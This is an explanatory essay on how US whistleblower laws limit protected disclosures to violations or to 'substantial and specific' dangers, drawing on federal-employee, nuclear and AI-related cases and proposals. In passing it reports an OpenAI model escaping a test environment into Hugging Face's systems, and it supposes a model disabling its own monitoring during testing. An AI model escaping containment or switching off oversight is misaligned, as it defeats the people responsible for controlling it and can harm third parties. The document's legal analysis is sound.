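# Which safety concerns whistleblower law protects, and whether they must be tied to a specific hazard

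## What whistleblower laws protect and how they can require a link to a hazard

A whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing workers for making certain kinds of reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the state's governor appointed, defines whistleblower protections as safeguards against retaliation for people who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing in an organisation. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion or any other punishment for the report. Each law covers only reports on certain subjects (its subject-matter scope), and a report within that scope is a protected disclosure.

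Some whistleblower laws protect a report of any breach of law, and some protect a report of danger to a single person. Others have a hazard link, which means the report must concern a particular kind of danger, occasionally a very large one.

In the United States, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from LawAI, a think tank on law and AI. Congress has passed separate laws for particular subjects, such as railroads, food, nuclear power and company accounts. States have their own statutes, and judges in many states let workers sue over a dismissal that violates a clear public policy, although LawAI notes that even a lawyer often cannot predict how such a suit will go.

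### What a worker must show

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, investigates retaliation complaints under 25 of these statutes. Its *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements that all of them share. The worker must have made a protected disclosure or done something else the statute protects, such as refusing unsafe work. Someone involved in the employer's decision to punish the worker must have known or suspected this. The punishment must be something that would discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up. Finally, the worker's protected act must have helped cause the punishment.

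A worker can prove several of these indirectly. OSHA's investigations manual gives the example of an anonymous complaint about the only lathe in a plant, where the employer can work out that the only lathe operator sent it. A dismissal soon after a report is some evidence that the report caused it. Statutes differ in how strong the causal link must be. Under some, the worker has to show that the punishment would not have happened without the report. Under most of the 25, the worker only has to show that the report contributed to the decision in any way, and the employer then avoids liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. OSHA calls this causal link a "nexus", a word lawyers also use for the unrelated link between a report and a hazard.

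A judge can often decide whether a disclosure falls within the statute without hearing a witness. On a motion to dismiss, the judge takes the worker's account as true and considers whether it describes a protected disclosure. If it does not, the case ends there, even if the retaliation is obvious. Proskauer's *Illinois Federal Court Grants Motion to Dismiss SOX Whistleblower Claim*, a law firm's case note, describes a worker who sued after his employer put him on unpaid leave. He sued under several laws, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 statute against fraud at public companies. The court dismissed the Sarbanes-Oxley claim because his allegations showed a concern for nuclear safety and no belief that he was reporting fraud.

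The best-known figures on how often this happens come from cases under the same Act. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined all of the more than 700 decisions the Department of Labor made on Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints in the Act's first three years. OSHA found for the worker in 13 of the 361 cases it resolved. It rejected 66.7% of cases on legal grounds, without considering the factual merits, and the department's administrative judges rejected 95.2% in the same way. Those percentages overstate the role of subject matter, since they also include workers who missed the 90-day deadline (a third of those who lost before the judges) and workers whose employers the Act did not cover. Even so, Moberly found that the judges required workers to be extraordinarily specific about the illegal conduct and turned away people who had reported fraud in general but not securities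 fraud.

Modesitt's *Why Whistleblowers Lose* (2013) examined 34 state decisions from early 2012 and found a different pattern in state courts. Causation was the most common reason workers lost. It was the deciding issue in 15 decisions, and in 13 of those the trial court had ruled against the worker. Her sample is small and comes from a commercial database, but the difference makes sense. Many state claims rest on broadly worded protection, so fewer workers lose because the law doesn't cover the subject of their report. Still, workers in her sample won on the merits only 9% of the time, compared with 6.5% before the judges in Moberly's study, and Modesitt suspected that something other than the stated legal ground was driving results. Broader protection may therefore not help many more workers win, even though it removes one reason they lose.

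What a report says also affects the other elements of a whistleblower claim. *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (2026) covers the case of Karl Wirth, a senior vice president at the software company Salesforce. In September 2022 he objected internally that the company was about to announce a product as "real-time" when it would not be for months. Salesforce dismissed him two days later. Wirth said he had believed the announcement would mislead shareholders. The judge ruled for Salesforce before trial because his actual objection, which could pass for an ordinary complaint about a schedule, gave the company no reason to suspect whistleblowing.

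### Violations and dangers

Suppose an engineer at a car maker thinks a new brake design is unsafe. The design passes every test in the regulations, but on long descents the brakes overheat and lose stopping power.

A law with a violation trigger protects an engineer only if she reports that someone has broken a law or rule. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, works this way. It covers breaches of any federal, state or local law, and LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for workers at frontier AI companies. But if a brake fades and still passes its tests, it may break no rule, and then the statute doesn't protect her for reporting it. A law with a danger trigger protects her for reporting the fading, whether or not it is lawful.

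A single law can protect reports of both violations and hazards. SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have protected an employee who reasonably believed either that a developer was breaking the bill's rules or that its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Broad-Cavanagh, *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*).

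### Four ways to narrow a danger trigger

A danger trigger sounds generous, and how generous it is depends on what the law adds to the word "danger".

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects activity related to workplace safety or health, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act*. The engineer's complaint is that the brakes will hurt customers on mountain roads, and customers are not in the workplace. She would have a better case if she had complained on behalf of the company's test drivers. Otherwise she needs a statute about vehicles. OSHA's list of whistleblower statutes includes one, whose partner agency is the national highway safety regulator, but none about AI.

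**Severity.** A law can limit protection to reports of dangers above a certain size. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. If a law applied a similar threshold to the brakes and counted each crash separately, the engineer would get no protection even if she expected the defect to kill 200 people, because each crash would kill only one or two. The rule for counting harm is easy to miss in a statute's definitions.

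Federal law protects some reports of a "substantial and specific danger". Saying "these brakes worry me" would probably not qualify. A memo saying that the brake fluid boils after eight minutes of continuous braking at full load would be much more likely to qualify. Courts may also require the danger to be ongoing. In *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016), a nuclear plant worker had objected to the severity grade an internal report gave to a breach of access-badge procedure. The Ninth Circuit held, over a dissent, that a single disagreement about one grade was not sufficiently linked to "a concrete, ongoing safety concern".

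This limit is a problem for hazards that nobody can yet describe well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers contractors on a hypothetical government programme to build artificial general intelligence, who could rely on the "substantial and specific danger" wording. A contractor might struggle to show that the danger is either substantial or specific, because experts disagree about the risks, and their nature and timing may be very hard to determine in advance. The paper mentions a proposal to protect instead anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would lower the probability of a catastrophe. Contractors who met that test would be protected even if they could not say how likely the catastrophe was.

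Very few laws require the worker to prove that the danger was real. Most require only a reasonable belief, one that a person with the same knowledge and training could hold, even if it proves wrong. If the engineer read her data competently and later tests cleared the brakes, a reasonable-belief law still protects her. It may well not protect her if she mistook Fahrenheit for Celsius, because a trained colleague would have caught the error. A law that requires only good faith, meaning honest belief, would protect her in both cases. LawAI quotes two statutes that refer to a "substantial and specific danger". The Illinois statute requires a "good faith belief" in the danger, while the federal statute for government employees requires that the worker "reasonably believe" it exists. LawAI treats the two standards as similar. Under OSHA's manual, the belief must generally be both honest and reasonable.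 One exception is a truck driver who refuses to drive because the trip would break a safety regulation, who is protected only if it really would have broken one.

The belief standard also applies to the other limits. Under a severity threshold, the engineer would have to believe, but not prove, that more than 50 people will die. If the statute says so, she would also need reasonable grounds for that belief. The threshold would therefore require her to believe much more than that the brakes fade.

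Whistleblower laws can also limit who may report and through which channel. If the engineer works for a contractor or takes her memo to a newspaper, she may lose protection that a colleague would keep for the same words. In congressional testimony reproduced by Fulcrum Inquiry (2008), Moberly complained that judges looked for the "right" type of misconduct, disclosed to the "right" type of person, at the "right" type of company. A legislature can loosen one limit while tightening another. LawAI favours a fairly broad definition of the danger that triggers protection for AI whistleblowers, and suggests that if companies worry about their trade secrets, the law could protect only reports to a designated government office.

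### Why AI made the question pressing

In most industries, it matters less whether a law protects reports of danger or only reports of illegal conduct, because after decades of regulation, conduct that creates a serious danger usually breaks some rule. Few rules have applied to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that, with a little manipulation, the model will give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. California's general whistleblower statute does not protect an employee who tells the government about this unless the release is unlawful.

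On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint publicly in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six stayed anonymous, TIME reported. The letter followed news that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and losing their vested equity. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign the promise.

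The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". Later accounts, including Sayidali and colleagues', tend to restate this as "not yet illegal". The original wording is more careful, because a risk that no AI rule addresses may still involve a breach of some general law, for instance if a company lies to investors about it. A worker who can show such a breach has a violation to report.

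The letter proposed four commitments by the companies rather than a statute. One was an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. The letter used the term "risk-related concerns" throughout without defining it, and the risks it listed ranged from entrenched inequality to human extinction. It therefore made a strong case against relying on the violation trigger alone, but left open how much narrower than "risk" a danger trigger should be.

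One option is to keep protection tied to violations of law and write more rules. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that the need for whistleblower protections "goes hand in hand with other rules". Every duty that a legislature places on AI developers gives workers another violation to report. But legislatures write rules for problems they already know about, and the signatories were worried about problems that no rule yet covered.

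### The case for a hazard link and the case for a broad scope

Supporters of a hazard link want to reserve strong legal protection for grave matters. Engineers often disagree about risk, and if every disagreement were a protected disclosure, an employer could hardly dismiss anyone on a safety team without risking a lawsuit. The Wirth and Sanders rulings both reflect that worry. Another argument is that broad protection could expose secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them, and could protect people who publish details that help an attacker. This seems a weaker reason to limit which subjects are protected, since a secure reporting channel, which LawAI itself suggests, would address most of the problem.

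Those who want a broad scope point out that a worker often has to decide whether to report a concern without a lawyer and with incomplete information. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, they write, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. They argue that someone who reasonably believes a model poses a grave risk should not have to identify a statutory violation first.

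Requiring a link to a hazard can demand an equally difficult judgement. An early version of SB 53 listed four ways a catastrophe could happen, and LawAI pointed out that a model giving expert help with conventional explosives would probably fall outside all of them. An employee who discovered this in testing would have had to check the finding against the list before reporting it. The meaning of "substantial and specific danger" also depends on how courts have interpreted it, although Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. Any wording leaves the worker some judgement to make, but the brake engineer is trained to judge whether a brake will fade, while neither she nor most lawyers could confidently say how many people it will kill.

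## US federal employees: a "substantial and specific danger"

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the statute that protects employees of the US federal government, section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the United States Code. An agency may not punish an employee for disclosing information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of one of five things:

- any violation of a law, rule or regulation
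- gross mismanagement
- grossly wasteful spending
- abuse of official authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The list includes both violations and dangers, and an employee's disclosure needs to fit only one of them. In a message to its staff, the US environmental regulator, EPA (2023), adds censorship of scientific research as a sixth subject and says employees may make lawful disclosures to anyone.

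The danger clause also matters outside government because California's frontier AI law borrows the phrase. Sayidali and colleagues note that the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act does too. Judges interpreting those laws will probably start from the decisions about federal employees.

### The clause from 1978 to 2012

Congress first protected these disclosures in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*, the same Act created the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board to investigate and decide retaliation complaints.

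Other parts of the list have changed since, but the wording of the danger clause has stayed the same. An older text of the section, *§ 2302. Prohibited Personnel Practices*, protects reports of ordinary "mismanagement", which Congress later narrowed to "gross mismanagement". Congress strengthened the protections in the *Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989*. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that heard these cases, then weakened them by reading exceptions into "any disclosure", according to the law firm Zuckerman Law's article *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act* (2019). Congress amended the list again in the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*, replacing "a violation" with "any violation", among other changes.

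The Senate committee that reported on the 1978 bill explained the clause with two examples, which the Federal Circuit quoted in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). The law would not protect an EPA employee's general complaint that the agency "is not doing enough to protect the environment", but it would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer's allegation that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate.

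The two examples differ in how precisely the employee identifies the problem. Neither depends on how likely an accident is. A reactor with a weak emergency cooling system may run for years without harming anyone, because the weakness matters only when something else goes wrong. The committee still chose a cooling defect as its clear case for protection.

### The Park Police chief

In February 2002 Teresa Chambers became chief of the US Park Police, who patrol federal parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force. On 20 November she described the effects to a *Washington Post* reporter. She said traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She also said she no longer had enough officers to protect Washington's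 green spaces, that 20 unarmed guards would soon start work around the monuments, and that she had asked for $8 million more for the following year. In an email to a congressional staff member she warned that a "staffing and resource crisis" was affecting the force's ability to prevent loss of life or the destruction of a monument.

The article appeared on 2 December. That evening her supervisor told her to give no more interviews without approval. He put her on leave three days later and proposed her dismissal on 17 December. She lost her job the following July. Two of the six charges concerned incidents from earlier in 2003 that the agency had not disciplined her for until she spoke out.

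The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled against her in 2006. It treated her remarks as a disagreement about policy, which it thought could be protected only if the policy's legitimacy was "not debatable among reasonable people". In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that the board had wrongly applied the test for gross mismanagement, a separate item on the list. An employee who disputes a policy may also be disclosing a danger that the policy causes, and the board had to consider that danger separately. The judges understood the board's mistake, since almost any decision about a police budget could be said to put somebody at risk.

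The current text of Section 2302 leads to the same result. Its definition of "disclosure" excludes communications about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal one of the listed subjects, including a substantial and specific danger.

The court then gave three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific:

- **Likelihood.** A danger that could cause harm only "under speculative or improbable conditions" should not earn protection.
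- **Timing.** Harm in the immediate or near future supports protection much more strongly than harm in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm.** This means the potential consequences.

The court said that likelihood and timing help determine whether a danger is specific, and that the nature of the harm helps determine whether it is substantial. It also cited *Sazinski* (1997), in which the board excluded any "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involved no particular person, place or thing, and *Herman* (1999), in which the Federal Circuit itself excluded a danger "only potentially arising in the future". Taken literally, *Herman* would exclude almost every warning, because a danger is by definition something that has not fully happened yet.

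Judge Mayer dissented in part. He agreed that policy and danger were separate questions, but he thought Chambers had warned only of "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors" and that sending the case back was pointless.

When the case went back to the board, its two members disagreed. The chairman would have protected several remarks, including those about the parkway and the green spaces, while the vice chairman would have protected none. The case then returned to the Federal Circuit, which relied on the parkway remark alone in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). The court found that more traffic accidents were a serious danger, that Chambers had named the cause, and that the harm was certain because it had already occurred. Her expertise in public safety helped to make her belief reasonable. The court did not protect the $8 million figure, because she had alleged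 no danger in connection with it. She argued that the figure was part of a single warning that too little money meant too few officers, which endangered the public, but the court judged the figure by itself.

The agency had based one charge on the parkway remark and two other remarks, so the whole charge failed. In January 2011 the board held, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), that the agency had not proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. The board cancelled her dismissal after she had been out of her job for seven years, and JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011) reports that the agency had 20 days to reinstate her.

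Chambers won because of her statements about car accidents. Her email warning about the monuments described a much worse harm, but the Federal Circuit did not decide whether it was protected, because the charges still in dispute did not rest on that email.

### The air marshal

Robert MacLean's disclosure was closer to a warning of catastrophe. In July 2003 the Department of Homeland Security warned of an al Qaeda plot to hijack airliners, with at least one attack possible by the end of the summer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals, who protect passenger flights from hijackers, and a few days later cancelled all their overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August.

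MacLean, a marshal stationed there, asked a supervisor why, and learned that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. An agent in the department's inspector general's office told him nothing could be done. MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter about the decision. Members of Congress criticised it, and within 24 hours of the story the TSA put marshals back on the flights. In 2006, after discovering that he was the source, the agency dismissed him for disclosing sensitive security information.

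The dispute before the Supreme Court in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) was about secrecy. The statute does not protect a disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law", or one that reveals information kept secret by executive order for national defence or foreign affairs. TSA regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure, and the government argued that these regulations counted as law.

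The Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to two. It reasoned that "law" had to mean something narrower than "law, rule, or regulation", a phrase Congress had used in the same sentence. Otherwise an agency could escape the statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The Act that required the regulations did not prohibit the disclosure either, because it left the TSA to decide which disclosures would harm security. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that Congress itself prohibits a disclosure when it orders an agency to prohibit it.

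The government also warned that the secrecy of security information would depend on the judgement of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees. The Court called such concerns legitimate but said that Congress or the president would have to address them. Congress could, for example, exempt the TSA from the statute, as it has exempted the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and four other intelligence bodies.

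The Court did not interpret the danger clause. The Federal Circuit had sent the case back to the board to decide whether MacLean met the statute's other requirements, and the Supreme Court affirmed that decision. He might not have needed the danger clause, because he also believed the cancellations broke a federal law requiring marshals on high-risk flights.

The *Chambers* factors can still be applied to MacLean's disclosure. The feared attack was only weeks away and could have killed many people. Nobody could say how likely hijackers were to choose an unguarded flight, and the probability for any single flight was surely small. But MacLean could identify the missions, the dates and the official warning, so it is hard to call the danger ill-defined.

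### How serious and how specific

The clause sets no minimum number of deaths and lists no hazards, and modest harms have satisfied it. The Federal Circuit cited several examples in its 2010 opinion. In *Wojcicki* (1996), the Merit Systems Protection Board protected an employee who revealed that sandblasting had made him cough up blood and was exposing other workers to similar risks. In *Woodworth* (2007), it allowed a claim by a man who said that missile residue had irritated his skin and eyes and given him sinus infections to proceed. In a case about hospital security, the board held that possible bodily injury to staff was serious enough to be substantial. The employee had listed particular security gaps and connected them to at least two incidents in which patients threatened medical staff. All three cases were about dangers to people at work, so "public health or safety" evidently includes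 the safety of colleagues.

The employee does not have to wait until someone is hurt. In *Braga* (1992) the board protected a designer of body armour who reported that the mines soldiers faced were far more powerful than those he had been told to design for. In *Johnston* (2008) an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right education and experience. The Federal Circuit let her claim go forward because she had described the risks in detail, though she still had to prove it. The court summarised these decisions by saying that successful employees had shown either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm".

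A report isn't protected when the danger is vague, remote or missing from what the employee said. Chambers's budget figure failed because her remark about it didn't include a danger. The board's chairman would also have denied protection to her remark about the unarmed guards but protected her complaint about the green spaces, which hardly seems more precise. His colleague rejected even the parkway remark, which the court later readily found specific. They had years to apply the same factors to the same newspaper article and still disagreed, so an employee deciding what to tell a reporter can't expect to predict the answer more reliably.

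### Unlikely disasters

The *Chambers* factors do not easily fit dangers that are very unlikely but very grave. A safety engineer would normally multiply the probability of an accident by the harm it would do. The court instead treated likelihood as part of specificity and severity as part of substantiality. A danger must be both specific and substantial, so a higher death toll does not obviously make up for a low probability.

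Suppose a federal engineer thinks that a dam has a 1-in-200 chance of failing this year and that a failure would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year, probably far more than the extra accidents on the parkway caused. Yet an agency's lawyer could fairly call the failure improbable.

But the court's phrase is better read as excluding speculation about how harm could occur. If improbability alone were enough to defeat a claim, the committee's reactor engineer might lose too. The reactor engineer, the armour designer and the employee in *Johnston* all pointed to a defect or a planned change and could explain how it would endanger people. The dam engineer would be in a similar position if she reported a crack she had measured. If she reasoned only from the failure rate of old dams, she would be closer to the EPA employee who complains that the agency does too little, even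 if her estimate was excellent. No decision described here settles whether this reading is correct, so she would be taking a risk by relying on it.

Even a well-described danger is harder to bring within the clause if it will not hurt anyone for 20 years, because of both the timing factor and *Herman*. Sometimes the employee can report a present fact instead. A government tester of AI models would have a weak claim if she said that future models might escape human control, but a stronger one if she reported that a particular model had switched off its own monitoring in last week's test and explained what it could damage if it did the same in use.

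An employee can still be protected when experts disagree, because her belief only has to be reasonable. Under the 2008 *Chambers* ruling, she also does not have to show that her employer's policy is indefensible. But that ruling concerned a policy debate, and if experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all, the agency can still cite this as a sign that the danger is speculative.

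## Nuclear plants and public companies: the "definitively and specifically" test

The nuclear industry's whistleblower law has no counterpart to the danger clause for federal employees. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act applies to companies that hold a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to their contractors, and to many contractors of the Department of Energy. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*, it protects a worker for:

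- telling the employer about an alleged violation of this Act or the Atomic Energy Act
- refusing to take part in a practice that either Act makes unlawful, after telling the employer what is illegal about it
- testifying about either Act before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding
- starting an enforcement proceeding, or testifying in one
- assisting in such a proceeding or "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of either Act

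The first two items protect workers who allege a violation, and the next two protect people who take part in official proceedings. Only the end of the last item, known as the catch-all, could cover a worker who reports a danger without alleging a violation. Courts first stretched its open wording to cover complaints that workers made to their own supervisors. Some then narrowed it by requiring such a complaint to concern nuclear safety "definitively and specifically", a condition that Congress never wrote into the Act.

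### The carpenter at Turkey Point

In 1987 the Act did not yet mention complaints to an employer. It protected workers who started a proceeding, testified in one, or assisted in a proceeding or "any other action". Roy Nichols had not taken part in a formal proceeding. He was a carpenter for Bechtel, the contractor that maintained the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida. That spring, during a shutdown for refuelling, he joined a temporary crew that had to use radioactively contaminated tools.

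Before each job, a radiation technician had to measure how contaminated the tools were and write the result on a tag. Nichols believed safety procedures required the technician to do this at the toolbox. His foreman told him that if no technician was at the checking station, the crew could carry the tools to one in a warehouse. Other workers also disagreed about the procedure, and the technicians themselves had given conflicting instructions. Nichols insisted on waiting at the toolbox. He complained to the foreman's supervisor and raised the matter with the technicians. The head of the radiation shift eventually decided Nichols was right about where to measure the tools. In April the foreman chose him as the first member of the crew to lose his job.

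The Labor Department's administrative judge thought Nichols had only "wondered" about the proper way to handle the tools. The Secretary of Labor disagreed, and the Eleventh Circuit sided with the Secretary. Judge Guy (1995), in *Bechtel Construction Company v. Secretary of Labor*, accepted the company's argument that the Act does not protect general inquiries about safety. But he found that Nichols had raised "particular, repeated concerns" about one procedure, and he agreed with the Secretary that questioning a supervisor's safety instructions is "tantamount to a complaint". In a footnote, however, he left open whether the Act protects general questions, so the case is weaker authority for excluding them than later courts have assumed.

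The court also had to decide whether a complaint to a supervisor counted as "any other action". The Secretary argued that those words would add nothing to the statute if they covered only formal proceedings. Every appeals court to rule on the point except the Fifth Circuit had agreed. Guy added that if the Act covered only formal steps, an employer could fire people for complaining internally before they could reach a government agency. Congress had by then settled the matter for newer cases with a 1992 amendment that expressly protects internal complaints.

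Nichols won his case but received only one month's back pay and no right to return, because the whole crew had lost their jobs within 30 days of his dismissal.

### The technician at the Cook plant

Gregory Sprague's case came from a similar job at the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan, where he tracked tools for a contractor, American Nuclear Resources. It was his first job at a nuclear plant, and he had been there about two weeks. On 19 March 1992, airborne radioactive material contaminated him while he was recovering tools from a work area. He complained to his supervisor that the radiation protection staff did not know what they were doing, because they had waited too long to spray the walls, a step that keeps radioactive material out of the air.

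The next day a scan of his body took two hours, compared with two minutes for his colleagues. Sprague became upset with the staff during the scan and demanded a copy of the results. They instead gave him a more readable report with the same information. Later that day his supervisor turned a planned temporary layoff into a permanent one, blaming his "interpersonal problems".

This account comes from the Labor Department, whose review board ruled for Sprague and whose lawyers defended that ruling. After the Sixth Circuit ruled against it, the department petitioned for a rehearing. Fitzpatrick (1998), an executive of the power company, sent the NRC a copy of that petition in *Communication of Additional Information*.

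Judge Siler wrote in the Sixth Circuit's opinion that the Act did not protect what Sprague had done. Later courts took from the case the rule that "an employee's acts must implicate safety definitively and specifically", as the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* quotes it. The judges relied on *Bechtel*, where the worker had won. They contrasted Nichols's repeated concerns about a procedure with Sprague's complaint about an "isolated incident involving a wall spraying". They said a single complaint could be enough, but it needed a closer connection to safety than Sprague's. They also found that the employer had dismissed Sprague for his behaviour, not his complaint, so he would have lost even without the new test.

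It is hard to see why Nichols's complaint had more to do with safety than Sprague's. Nichols objected to where technicians measured contaminated tools, while Sprague objected to a failure that he believed had just exposed him to radiation. The differences the court found were mostly matters of form. Nichols had complained several times, to several people, about an instruction that applied to every job, while Sprague had complained rudely about one event. Past harm helped Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, because the accidents on the parkway proved that the danger was real, but in Sprague's case the court treated it as an incident that was over.

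The department's petition argued that Sprague had reported a likely breach of the rules. NRC regulations require plants to keep workers' radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and the agency's guidance recommends keeping contaminated surfaces wet, by spraying them if necessary. Another regulation makes workers responsible for promptly reporting any condition that may cause a violation or unnecessary exposure. Sprague had therefore done what the regulations required, and the ruling allowed his employer to dismiss him for it. The petition also warned that if the Act protected only continuing complaints, an employer would do best to dismiss a worker after the first complaint.

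The point about the regulations is the stronger of the two, because the judges had accepted that one complaint could sometimes suffice. It also shows how much a worker's choice of words can matter. Since the 1992 amendment, a worker who tells a supervisor that late spraying broke the exposure rules fits the first item on the statute's list and may not need the catch-all. He has a much harder case if he says only that the radiation staff are incompetent, even if he is complaining about the same walls.

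### A known problem with a disputed grade

The Ninth Circuit declined to protect David Sanders's objection to a severity grade. Sanders was a maintenance manager with 19 years at Energy Northwest in Washington state. His plant graded internal reports of possible safety violations on a scale from Alpha, which required the most work to review and correct, to Delta. In late 2010 his department received a Bravo because several contractors had left without handing in their access badges on time. About two weeks later, the security department was responsible for a similar lapse by one departing employee, and managers reduced that grade from Bravo to Charlie. Sanders told the plant manager that the reduction reflected lower standards than the plant expected. He said he would "let it go" but did not agree.

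The trial court ruled against him in 2014 under the Sixth Circuit's test. It reasoned that nobody doubted the plant would deal with the lapse, and that he disagreed with his colleagues only about how urgently and thoroughly to do so. He had also proposed changes to the badge procedure that would save time and money, and argued that they served safety by freeing staff and funds for safety programmes. The court pointed out that, by that reasoning, any cost-cutting idea would qualify.

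In the appeal *David Sanders v. Energy Northwest*, Judge Leavy (2016) wrote for the majority that Sanders had no first-hand knowledge of the lapses before the internal reports appeared. The company already knew about them and had started to fix them. Nothing suggested that management had neglected or hidden a hazard, or that a problem rated "Charlie" would go uncorrected.

Judge Graber dissented, writing that the statute does not require managers to neglect a problem before a worker can complain about it, or the problem to be concrete and ongoing. She noted that even the Sixth Circuit had described continuing concerns as typical of protected complaints, not required for them. In her view, a worker who insists on a faster or more complete solution to a known problem plainly falls within the catch-all provision. Pillsbury (2016), a law firm, reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear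 the case with a larger panel.

Graber's reading is closer to the statute's text. The majority had a practical concern, since managers at the plant graded reports together and disagreements were part of the work. But a plant can neglect a hazard by giving it too low a grade, and the managers who grade reports are best placed to notice.

Because the court held that the Act did not protect Sanders's objection, no jury considered the company's account of his dismissal. Energy Northwest said it dismissed him for improperly approving payments to the father of his daughter's child. Graber thought a reasonable jury could find that this explanation was a pretext. She cited evidence including a remark to Sanders by the head of security: "That's twice and I owe you one."

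### Which complaints meet the test

The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, has sometimes found a definite link to safety in an unlikely complaint. In *Kester v. Carolina Power & Light* (2003), an employee told company officials that his supervisor had tried to blackmail him into taking the blame for falsified access clearances. Although blackmail is not itself a nuclear hazard, the board decided that his report met the test. The employee wanted to speak honestly to an NRC investigator, and his department was the first line of defence against unauthorised people entering the company's nuclear plants.

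A worker who reports an obvious danger can still be unprotected if the statute does not cover that kind of danger. In *Carpenter v. Bishop Well Services* (2009), a rig worker told OSHA about high pressure in hoses and missing handrails. The board held that he had reported no nuclear, pipeline or environmental hazard, so the statutes he relied on did not protect him.

It is harder to tell whether complaints about staffing meet the test. In *Hoffman v. NextEra Energy* (2013), the assistant operations manager of a nuclear plant argued that he had disclosed safety-related problems with staffing and maintenance. The board upheld a judge's finding that eight of his communications did not definitively and specifically concern nuclear safety. By contrast, OSHA describes a worker who complained that he had to work longer than NRC limits allowed, without proper authorisation. The Act protected him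 because those limits exist to prevent tiredness that could make a reactor unsafe. The NRC had already linked long hours to reactor accidents, whereas Hoffman had to link staffing to safety himself, in conversations about routine matters.

Workers can therefore tie a concern to a hazard more easily where detailed safety rules exist, because they can point to a rule's purpose. This makes a danger trigger less useful to the workers who need it most, those worried about something no rule covers.

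In a footnote to *Hoffman*, the board acknowledged "some concern about the propriety" of applying the test to the catch-all. It left the question for another case because Hoffman would have lost under any reading it might adopt. *Williams v. Mason & Hanger* (2002) had already set out a less demanding standard for workers who handled nuclear weapons. A complaint had to refer to a particular practice, condition, instruction or event, and the worker had to reasonably believe that compliance with nuclear safety standards was in question. The worker did not have to name the standard or prove that anyone had broken it.

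OSHA's guidance to its investigators takes a similar approach. A report must be specific enough for the employer to investigate it and understand how it relates to nuclear safety, but the worker needs no "magic words". The guidance gives the example of a janitor who refuses to enter parts of a plant and will say only that "it just isn't safe". The Act probably does not protect him, because his employer cannot tell what to investigate. The guidance describes the Sixth Circuit's test as a way to exclude complaints that relate to nuclear safety only vaguely or speculatively. If courts used the test only for that purpose, Sprague's complaint should have passed, because his supervisor knew which staff, walls and delay he meant.

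Workers can also keep their protection when they are mistaken. A machinist at a manufacturer of pumps and valves for nuclear plants told quality-control colleagues that some parts were defective. They tested the parts and found nothing wrong, yet OSHA cites his case as an example of activity the catch-all protects. The feared harm need not reach the public. A concern about a worker's own exposure to radiation is enough, even though the environmental whistleblower statutes do not cover concerns that relate only to a worker's health on the job.

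The link can even depend on which agency regulates the building. OSHA gives the example of an office where electrical cords across the floor could trip people. If the office belongs to a medical research centre with an NRC licence, a worker who complains about the cords must rely on section 11(c), the general workplace safety law. If it belongs to a national laboratory that a contractor runs for the Department of Energy, the nuclear statute covers the same complaint, because the Department of Energy has adopted OSHA's workplace safety rules and the NRC has not.

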